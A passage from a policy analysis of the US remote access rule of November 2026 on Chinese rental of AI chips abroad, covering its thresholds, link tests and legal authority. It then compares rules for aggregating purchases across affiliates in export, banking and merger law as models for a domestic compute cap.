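Renting alone does not show that a company was avoiding a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and no law restricts their purchases. INF Tech's rental is weak evidence of avoidance, since a startup that needed 2,304 chips might well have rented them even if it could have bought them. Tan adds that this many chips could adapt an existing frontier model but would be far too few to train a new one.

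ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are a better test, because they run their own clouds and would normally own much of their hardware. ChinaTalk reports that a US House disclosure in November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The companies needed licenses because the controls also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated. The chips would have provided almost as much compute as all Chinese companies were renting. These applications are the strongest evidence that large Chinese companies would have bought more if they could, although they may have wanted the H200s in addition to their leases.

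Chinese technology companies rent chips abroad mainly to train models, which Chinese chips do not yet do well, according to a Financial Times report summarized by the Russian outlet The Insider. After the new rule, Tencent said that its cloud business mostly runs inference (answering users' queries with finished models), which domestic chips can handle, but that the rule would slow the training of its next model. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, analyzed six leading models from four Chinese labs and concluded that they had probably been trained on Blackwell chips. The labs could not have bought those chips legally, but the analysis cannot distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

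Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to run AI in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies account for about half of the value of online sales of goods in the main Southeast Asian economies, according to congressional-commission testimony by Cory (2026). Users get faster answers from nearby data centers, and Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) describes technology companies moving compute closer to them. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, lists laws requiring data to stay in a country among the main reasons for the region's growth. Johor also has fairly cheap electricity and good undersea cable connections. ByteDance told people involved in the Aolani plan that it wanted the chips for research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

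These reasons explain why ByteDance wants chips in Malaysia but not why it rents them, since with a license it could have served the same customers from chips it owned there.

Price is harder to rule out as a reason for renting. Oracle's lease came to $70,000 per chip over five years, or about $1.60 an hour, compared with $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract in August 2026. If the chips were Blackwells, Tencent would have paid Oracle little more per chip, including electricity and the building, than the $64,000 Datasection paid to buy B300s. A company free to buy might have rented at that price. But neither Oracle nor Tencent said which chips the lease covered, and the Osaka contract cost much more, at $81,000 per chip for the first three years.

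Renting can also be quicker. Datasection signed its Osaka contract in July 2025 and expected revenue from September. When the customer asked for more chips sooner, Datasection supplied them from another company's servers within weeks. Chinese companies had another reason to rent abroad, because Beijing was restricting the use of Nvidia chips at home. The Oracle lease would have given Tencent processors that neither the US nor the Chinese government would let it use in China.

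The US controls therefore explain most renting of Blackwell chips for training, but a smaller and unknown share of renting for other purposes. A domestic cap that covered only purchases would probably push US developers toward renting even faster, since they already have suppliers and contracts.

### The months before the rule, and the first reactions

Chinese companies had warning that the United States might restrict renting. Early in 2026 the House passed a bill to allow such restrictions, and by autumn the press had reported a Commerce Department review. Tencent's capital spending rose 176% from a year earlier to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter, partly because of advance payments for compute, and reached 81.4 billion in the third. This spending and the 30% deposit on the Oracle lease look like a rush to reserve capacity while it was still available. However, rising demand for AI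 would have produced much of the same spending, and the new capacity in Johor must have been under construction well before any rule was close.

Suppliers began to pull back before the rule came out. The Financial Times reported in early November that Nvidia was telling its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia also warned chip buyers about legal risk under the House bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Like the January rule's ratio for H200 sales, the 51% requirement limits each supplier but sets no limit for any single customer.

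BIS announced the remote access rule on November 16, and shares in Tencent and other Chinese cloud providers fell the next day. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* reports that Tencent told analysts on November 18 that its cloud revenue would not suffer much, but that its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and expected them to slow its next model. Companies have reasons to play down bad news to investors, so Lau's comment about the model is more informative than the forecast about revenue. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

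Bankers also quickly began to reconsider financing Aolani's chip purchase for ByteDance, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. This could matter more than any inspection, because an operator that cannot borrow against a lease cannot buy the chips.

Datasection seemed to be the first company hurt by the new rule. It cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89%, and its shares lost half their value in four days. A Taiwanese newspaper article, 聯合新聞網's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, linked the collapse to the rule. Datasection itself blamed delays at three data centers, slow progress on other projects and contract penalties. Its earlier announcements support much of that account. In August, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) had already reported the delays and the end of the extra order it had been serving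 from another company's chips. That order accounted for ¥79.9 billion of the original ¥162.2 billion forecast, so more than half of the cut came from business lost three months before the rule.

No lease had to end at once. Existing arrangements that qualify have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which ones qualify. The rule's effect can therefore only be forecast so far. ChinaTalk estimates how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays them by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay them by five or six months, and stopping all of it by about a year if the relationship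 holds that far.

The rule's effect depends on how many licenses BIS grants, how many rentals escape notice, and how BIS interprets an exemption for systems that recommend content to users. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor if DayOne's main tenant is ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. Industry insiders quoted by the Journal said Chinese companies are also looking for data centers in the United States and Europe to use through local companies without obvious ties to China. The insiders considered such arrangements risky and doubted that there were clusters large enough for training. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to close off most remote access for Chinese labs.

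## Limiting rented access: the United States rule of November 2026

BIS regulates goods, and renting out a chip does not move it. The remote access rule therefore attaches the limit to the hardware. A company needs a license to ship an advanced chip abroad, or to put it to a new use there, if it knows that the chip will serve a data center that supplies more than a set amount of compute to Chinese and certain other companies. The license requirement falls on the companies that sell chips and run data centers, not on the customer who rents.

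The stated aim of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the rule's name for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS had in mind, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The rule's emphasis on training explains some choices that would be odd in a general limit on compute.

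### Whose compute counts

The control is in a new section, 744.24, of the US export regulations. It covers the AI chips that BIS already controlled, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and kept the existing performance cutoffs for chips. US export rules normally ignore a small share of American parts in a product made abroad, but under the new section, a company that knows of the restricted use cannot rely on that allowance for a foreign-made server containing Nvidia chips.

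The rule covers any customer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese when renting compute, as it already did when buying it.

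It is harder to tell whether the rule covers a company with Chinese owners but no Chinese parent. An AI startup might, for example, move its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore while its founders, who still live in Shanghai, keep 60% of the shares. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review (2026), and it expects data centers to check whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. But that expectation appears in a note about what suppliers must find out, while the license requirement itself refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents.

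Lawyers read the combination differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies that Chinese persons own or control. Holland & Knight writes only that the note appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control. Read literally, the rule would let the founders' company rent freely, but a supplier that knew about their 60% stake would take a risk by renting to it. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by putting the ownership test in the clause that sets the limit.

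The rule counts compute that a data center provides "to or for" these companies. "To" covers a direct rental. According to BIS's preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, "for" covers a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Renting through an intermediary therefore does not avoid the rule. If the Financial Times was right that Tencent uses Datasection's chips in Osaka, the contract through NowNaw counts. Those 5,000 B200s have 15 times the computing power needed for the rule to apply.

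Providing models is a much wider category than training them. A Japanese developer might rent 5,000 H100s, train a model mainly for Japanese customers, and license it to one company in Shanghai. The developer would then be providing a model to a Chinese company, but it is unclear whether all 5,000 chips would count or only those used to serve the Shanghai company. If all of them count, a small sale could bring a large data center under the rule, and the operator could not easily find out about the sale.

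### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The license requirement applies when a data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. National Law Review converted this threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
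| B300 chip (newer Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $15.6 million at the August 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, which a medium-sized company could afford. Even at full speed, the chips would take more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a license. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta, the smallest lease that journalists have described in detail, total 83 million TPP, about seven times the threshold. A limit this low covers nearly every rental that could help train a large model, along with many that could not.

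TPP is a rate, so the threshold measures how much computing power customers can use at one time. This is closest to reach, one of the four quantities that a cap could count. But the rule adds up TPP for each data center or group of linked data centers, not for each customer. No one keeps a total of what ByteDance rents from all its suppliers. A cap on a single developer would need that total, and the remote access rule offers no model for keeping one.

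### Seven hundred chips at each of five sites

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of five data centers that belong to one operator in Malaysia. At each site it has access to 700 × 15,832 = 11.08 million TPP, just under the threshold. Across all five it has 3,500 chips and 55.4 million TPP, more than four and a half times the threshold. The rule's effect depends on whether the sites are linked.

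According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the definition, facilities are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If the five sites work this way, the operator is providing 55.4 million TPP and needs a license to start the service. Anyone who knows about the rental also needs a license to ship more covered chips to those sites. If each site runs on its own, the operator is providing 11.08 million TPP at each, and section 744.24 requires no license.

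The November 2023 license requirement on chips "for" a company based in one of the listed countries may still apply. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS explained that chips are "for" such a company if it bought them, directly or indirectly, or if it is the data center's only remote user or its main one, meaning that it has more than 50% of the total compute. This requirement has no 12-million threshold, so it can apply to a small data center whose main customer is such a company.

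The table shows how the two tests combine in the example. The fourth arrangement adds a second, unrelated Chinese customer that rents 100 H100s at each site.

| Arrangement | TPP provided | More than 12 million? | More than 50% of a site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five linked sites with 3,000 H100s each | 55.4 million in total | Yes | No (23%) |
| Five unlinked sites with 3,000 H100s each | 11.1 million per site | No | No (23%) |
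| Five unlinked sites with 1,000 H100s each | 11.1 million per site | No | Yes (70%) |
| Five unlinked sites with 3,000 H100s each, and a second customer | 12.7 million per site, if the customers are added together | Unresolved | No (27% for both) |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add up the compute it provides to separate customers. The wording favors adding it up, because the threshold applies to what a data center provides "to or for companies" in the listed countries, and nothing in that phrase limits it to one company at a time. But the plural could also be just the usual way of describing a category of customer. If operators did not have to add up compute across customers, one site could provide 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies without a license under this section. An operator that wants to be safe will add it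 up. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how operators must add up compute among the main subjects on which companies should consider sending BIS comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

The meaning of "linked" is also uncertain in some cases. A major cloud provider normally moves data and workloads among its sites, so its data centers are probably linked even if a particular customer's chips are not. A neocloud's five stand-alone clusters are probably not linked. It is less clear whether sites count as linked if the operator keeps them apart but the customer copies data between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that did so openly would be avoiding the rule rather than evading it.

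Splitting chips across unlinked sites hinders training a large model much more than answering users' queries, as with the unlinkable chips in the draft permit scheme. If linked, the 3,500 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 167 days at full speed, but a single site would need more than two years. The link test therefore suits a rule against training frontier models. But a domestic cap meant to limit a developer's total compute should count every site, linked or not.

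BIS can act on arrangements that technically stay under the threshold by notifying a company that it needs a license for particular customers or transactions because of an unacceptable risk that chips will end up in the restricted use. BIS could send such a notice to the Malaysian operator in the example. But it first has to learn about the five rentals, and the operator does not have to report rentals below the threshold.

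### Treating a new tenant as a transfer

If the limit applied only when chips were shipped, an operator could buy chips for European customers and give the capacity to a Chinese company a year later. To prevent this, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a handover inside a foreign country, even if no chip moves. An operator that starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies is therefore legally transferring its own hardware, and needs a license to do so.

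The requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if another company imported them. A supplier that ships chips without a license must also warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later requires permission from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The warning makes it harder for an operator in Malaysia to claim that it did not know about the American rule.

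A domestic cap would need a similar provision for growth after signing. A developer might rent 50,000 chips under a contract that lets it take 100,000 more, and a rule that covered only the first delivery would miss the increase. But a domestic legislature could write that any increase in a customer's capacity counts, without having to describe it as a transfer of chips.

### What a supplier must find out

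The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. This standard can reward ignorance, since a chip seller that never asks about its customer's tenants may truthfully say that it did not know. BIS added a note to section 744.24 to remove that advantage.

The seller must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks have to establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers, so a chip seller needs to learn about companies it has no contract with. If the data center refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information, BIS calls this a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the restricted use and therefore needs a license.

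The word "unable" may cause the most trouble. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information that suppliers will now ask for. An honest operator whose customer refuses to name its owners would struggle to buy more chips until it renegotiated, just as a dishonest one would. That is hard on the honest operator, but it gives every company in the chain a reason to put disclosure clauses into its contracts, which BIS could not have imposed contract by contract.

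Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. Indosat's sale would have been a simple case, because the server seller had found INF Tech as the customer. The presumption is less effective against a front company with plausible owners and complete paperwork, because the company raises no red flag and the seller satisfies its duty by collecting the papers. A seller also has little leverage over an operator that does not plan to buy more chips.

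The presumption is worth copying for a cap on a domestic developer, with one change. The regulator usually knows who the developer is, but needs each supplier to report how much compute the developer uses. If a supplier will not report the amount, the equivalent clause would let the regulator assume that the developer uses everything the supplier has available.

### Services that had already started

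The transfer provision does not obviously apply to a data center that was already serving Chinese companies on November 19, since its use of the chips has not changed. BIS wrote a separate paragraph for these operators. An operator that wants to keep providing a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

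BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls it reasonable to expect that the phrase includes anything above 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale also infers that BIS had this threshold in mind. It is harder to tell what happens to an operator that misses the deadline because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that continued without a license might be breaking the law or only risking its future supply of chips.

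That difference matters most for operators that have finished building. Losing supply would be a severe penalty for Bridge or DayOne if they plan to keep expanding in Johor, and for the customers who depend on that growth. It would matter much less to an operator with one full data center and a tenant on a five-year lease. If the threat covers only future exports, such an operator could in theory keep serving its tenant until the lease ends, although it would have trouble replacing failed chips.

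BIS will review applications case by case. This is formally more lenient than its policy on sales, because BIS presumes that it will refuse most sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, according to A&O Shearman. A Chinese company that could not get a license to buy Blackwells might therefore get permission to rent them. Case-by-case review also lets BIS leave applications undecided, as it did with ByteDance's and Alibaba's H200 applications. If BIS has not acted on an application by February 17, the operator has no license, so the rule has the effect of a ban even though BIS has not refused the application.

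A transition clause in a domestic cap should specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. It could let existing service continue at its current size until the regulator decides, so that a delay would prevent growth without cutting anyone off.

### Recommendation systems and data centers in the United States

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which BIS defines as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. Online shop suggestions and social media feeds qualify. Greenberg Traurig points out that any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. Anyone who relies on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS made the exception because, in its view, recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security.

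This exception is difficult to check because the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. A cloud operator can see from billing records how much a customer uses, but it usually knows much less about what the customer is computing. The word "exclusively" helps if it forces a company like ByteDance to run its recommenders on separate machines, because an inspector can then ask why those machines are exchanging data with the company's other machines.

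Summaries of the exception differ on what must serve only recommenders. Holland & Knight describes an exemption for compute that does so, while WilmerHale describes one for a data center that provides compute only for recommenders. Suppose ByteDance uses 5,000 H100s at one site for recommendations and 700 for training. On the first reading, only the 700 count and the operator stays under the threshold, while on the second, the operator loses the exception and all 5,700 count. The first reading fits the purpose better, but it requires more trust that the two groups of chips are kept separate.

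A domestic cap would prompt requests for similar exceptions, probably for medical research or for serving existing customers. For each exception, the regulator would have to find out what chips are used for as well as who has them. A fixed extra allowance for the favored purpose, unlike an exception without a ceiling, would limit the damage from a false claim.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because the license requirement applies to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in Virginia has undergone none of these. A Chinese company can therefore rent an amount of compute in Virginia that would need a license in Johor. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for American companies that run data centers abroad, so Oracle would need a license to serve ByteDance in Malaysia above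 the threshold.

The rule separately requires a license to ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but does not apply this requirement to shipments to US-headquartered companies there if the supplier reports to BIS each month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the number of chips and their TPP. BIS will therefore have a record of how much capacity American companies are building in each country, but not of who rents it.

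### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS first advised that computing services fell outside its regulations in an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Companies built a large rental business on that reasoning. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

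The bill that BIS had backed, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the 2018 law underlying export controls to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Critics of the rule can cite BIS's support for the bill, and Congress's description of it as an expansion of BIS's authority, as evidence that BIS lacked this authority under existing law.

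BIS's case starts with Section 744.24, which requires a license for sending chips to a data center with a known use. Export law has long allowed the government to restrict goods because of how the buyer will use them. The 2009 opinion was about a company that sells computing time, and BIS did not promise in it to ignore computing time when deciding where chips could go. BIS had already made a related demand in its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which required Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen their own users to prevent unauthorized remote access. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS describes the new rule as a logical extension of its controls on physical shipments. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise presents it as aligning the treatment of remote use with that of shipments.

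This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already abroad. When a Malaysian operator takes on a Chinese tenant, it ships nothing and sells only computing time, which is very close to the activity that the 2009 opinion left unregulated. BIS can reply that its regulations already treated a change in the use of an item as a transfer. The argument is weakest for requiring a license for existing tenants, because neither the location nor the use of the chips changes. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

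BIS's most doubtful claim is that the 2023 control already covered some past rentals. The agency advises companies that violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. The claim has some support, because the phrase "for an entity" is broad and a company that rents a whole data center for five years gets most of what a buyer gets. The claim is stronger when a Chinese company paid for the chips indirectly, since that resembles an ordinary purchase through an agent.

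Against it, National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and that in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services to China. The 50% figure comes from a preamble that BIS published three years after the control took effect. A company that leased out chips in 2024 could have read the regulation and BIS's published advice without finding that figure. A court might hesitate to punish that company even if it accepted BIS's reading for the future.

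The share also depends on what counts as a "data center". On BIS's reading, the 2025 sale would have needed a license if INF Tech's 2,304 chips were all of the AI chips in Indosat's Jakarta building, but not if they were a small part of them. If several operators share a building, each operator's part might count as a separate data center. Cloud providers that met Nvidia's reported 51% minimum for non-Chinese customers at every site would stay below the 50% line. They could still exceed the 12-million threshold, because 1% of a large data center's chips can be enough.

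Operators must now decide whether to disclose old rentals. Disclosure may reduce a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence for a case that rests on an interpretation a court might reject. Most of this uncertainty comes from applying an export law to a service. A legislature that wanted to cap a domestic developer's rented compute could regulate the service itself, with a stated quantity and starting date, without having to decide whether a chip that stayed in its rack had been transferred.

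## Deciding whose purchases are added together

A law that caps compute per customer has to define "customer" as carefully as it defines the quantity. Suppose each customer may use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents at a time, and the customer is whichever company signs the contract. A developer that wants 500,000 can set up four more companies, for a few hundred dollars each in filing fees, and sign five contracts. It would be complying with the law, so a supplier would find no violation even if it checked every signature.

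Stricter definitions make this kind of avoidance harder. If the law adds together the purchases of all companies with the same majority owner, the developer has to give up its majority stake in each new company. If it groups companies by who runs them, the developer has to stop running them. If it counts all compute that ends up working for the developer, the only way to stay under the limit is to use less. But stricter definitions take more work to check, and they affect companies that were not trying to avoid the limit.

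### Five ways to define a customer

| Test | Catches | Misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity: who signed the contract? | One company renting from several suppliers, if someone adds up the bills | A second company with the same owner | Very low |
| Headquarters: where do the company and its ultimate parent have their head offices? | A foreign subsidiary of a company in a restricted country | A company that moves its head office but keeps the same people | Low, mostly from public records |
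| Ownership share: who owns at least a set percentage? | A subsidiary under another name | An affiliate just below the percentage that the buyer runs anyway | Moderate, but high if holding companies stand in between |
| Actual control: who makes the decisions? | A minority affiliate whose directors the buyer chooses | An independent contractor that works only for the buyer | High, because someone must read private agreements and judge them |
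| Final benefit: whose models does the compute train or run? | A reseller or contractor that passes compute on | A model that another company trains for itself and later sells to the buyer | Highest, because it requires records of what the chips were doing |

The legal entity test is easy to apply because cloud companies already meter each customer's use, as Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The headquarters test, which the remote access rule uses, suits limits on whole countries. It helps little with a cap on one domestic developer, because thousands of unrelated companies have head offices in California. The useful part of the test for such a cap is that it traces a subsidiary to its ultimate parent.

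A US regulator could not simply look up who owns a neocloud's customers. In 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that works against money laundering, stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to it. The change exempted more than 99% of the entities that had previously had to report, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). State requirements vary in scope, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The regulator would therefore have to make developers list their own affiliates, which is practical if the cap covers only a handful of developers.

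### The BIS affiliates rule

BIS has already had to replace a legal entity test with an ownership test. Its Entity List used to cover a named company and its branches, but not a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from it. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, which it had to keep publishing rules to add one by one.

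The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C, and listed Company B owns 15%. Their combined stake is 50%, so the restrictions apply to Company C. They also apply to Company D if Company C owns half of it.

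BIS treats Company C as if it were on the list itself, so a listed company can't escape the rule by adding more layers of half-owned companies. If BIS multiplied the shares instead, A and B would have only 25% of Company D (50% of 50%), and one extra layer would be enough to escape.

BIS chose 50% because the Treasury's sanctions office already used it, so exporters could reuse their existing checks. It invited comments on whether the figure should be lower. A smaller stake or a shared director is only a red flag that calls for more investigation. If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but doesn't know how much, it has to find out, apply for a license or find an exception it can use. Sellers are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about ownership can still be a violation.

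BIS expected only about 245 extra license applications a year, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2025). That figure leaves out most of the work, because exporters also have to investigate customers who turn out to need no license. Foley Hoag concluded in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) that companies could not comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners.

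The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year, starting November 10, 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, the new end date of the two governments' truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule, which will return after that date unless the agency acts again. While the rule is suspended, the November listing of Megaspeed does not automatically restrict any legally separate foreign subsidiaries it may have.

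The rule was in force for six weeks, too short a time to show whether listed companies would have cut their stakes to 49%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the rule depends on ownership and not control, so a listed company could own 49% of another company and choose its directors without triggering the automatic restriction. The rule also excludes US companies, so a domestic cap could use its ownership calculation but would need a different scope.

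### How banks add up cash

American banking law has dealt with split transactions for much longer. Since 1972, banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people soon learned to avoid the reports by splitting their deposits. The Treasury responded in 1987 by requiring banks to add transactions together.

The current clause, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to add together all cash transactions made in one business day, at any of its US branches, if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person". Deposits and withdrawals are totaled separately. If someone deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on Monday, and the bank knows this, it must file a report on the $12,000 total.

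A buyer could get around that clause by waiting until Tuesday or using a second bank. A separate ban on structuring covers both. The regulation, reprinted as QuickCEN's *§1010.314 Structured transactions*, forbids splitting transactions to evade a report. The definition of structuring, which QuickCEN also reprints, includes amounts that never exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The law therefore combines a one-day total that requires no proof of intent with an offense that isn't limited to one day but requires proof of purpose.

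Banks also have to decide when to treat two companies as one. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if the same person owns both. Facts such as shared staff at a shared address, or repeated use of one company's account to pay another's bills, can overturn the presumption. In FinCEN's example, Companies A and B share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds. If A deposits $6,000 and B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report $11,000.

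FinCEN's control test uses facts that a bank sees in its ordinary work. Cloud companies see similar facts, such as one customer paying another's bills, or the same engineers logging in to both accounts. But FinCEN presumes that businesses are independent, which suits a system with millions of small businesses. A frontier developer has lawyers and few affiliates, so a cap can instead count affiliates' purchases as the developer's own unless the developer proves that the affiliates are independent.

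### Merger law ignores the device

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 also sets a reporting threshold, requiring the parties to a merger or acquisition above a certain size to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before closing the deal. The rules trace each party to its ultimate parent, and a company counts as controlling another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to name at least half of the directors. If a buyer purchases a company's shares in installments, the rules add the shares it already holds to the new ones.

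Section 801.90 of the merger rules covers what those definitions miss. If the parties use a transaction or other device to avoid filing, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. A buyer that split one purchase into two to avoid filing would have to file as if it had made one.

The structuring ban makes it an offense to split purchases. The merger clause adds split purchases together, so splitting them doesn't help a buyer avoid filing, and buyers face penalties only if they then fail to file. The merger approach fits compute better because developers have many lawful reasons to divide their orders. OpenAI, for example, rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a regulator could add the three amounts together without proving why OpenAI divided them.

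Both clauses depend on purpose, which is a weakness because a company that wants to avoid a threshold can usually point to some other reason for its arrangement, such as tax or financing. It is also hard to measure how much the merger clause deters, because a deal that avoids notification leaves no filing to count. A disregard clause works best as a backstop to a rule that adds purchases together whatever the motive.

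### False alarms and the cost to honest customers

The banking rules have produced much better, though mixed, evidence. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Officials at many law enforcement agencies told GAO that the $10,000 rule pushes criminals into more detectable behavior, such as splitting deposits. This is evidence that splitting often leaves traces, although nobody knows how many splits the banks miss.

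Institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's database. The volume is high partly because the Treasury never raised the reporting threshold, which would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Adjusting it for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. In September 2026, the Treasury was considering raising thresholds and taking account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

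Many banks told GAO that the duty to add transactions together raised their spending on staff and software, and they disagreed about what it required. One large bank collected details from anyone who deposited $500 or more in cash, while three others did so only above $10,000.

Much of the difficulty comes from the words "by or on behalf of", which require a bank to combine transactions that the same person carries out as well as those that benefit the same person. If an employee deposits $5,000 of her own money and later $6,000 for her employer, the bank has to file a report. Two banks suggested combining transactions only by beneficiary. Some officials complained that very large combined reports join unrelated transactions, and one bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties. For the same reason, a compute cap should add up purchases by beneficiary. Otherwise, a reseller that places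 orders for fifty customers would look like one very large buyer.

Enforcement of the structuring ban did more serious harm. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reviewed the Internal Revenue Service's seizures of money from 2012 to 2015. Of the 278 investigations in which the source of the money could be determined, 91% involved legally earned money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 of them there was also no tax violation, and the owners forfeited $17.3 million, ABA Banking Journal (2017) reported.

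The law bans structuring whatever the source of the money, so these cases were not strictly false alarms. But the ban exists to expose crime, and in most of these cases investigators had found no crime except the splitting. According to TIGTA, the tax agency later stopped seizing legally earned money in structuring cases, except in exceptional circumstances.

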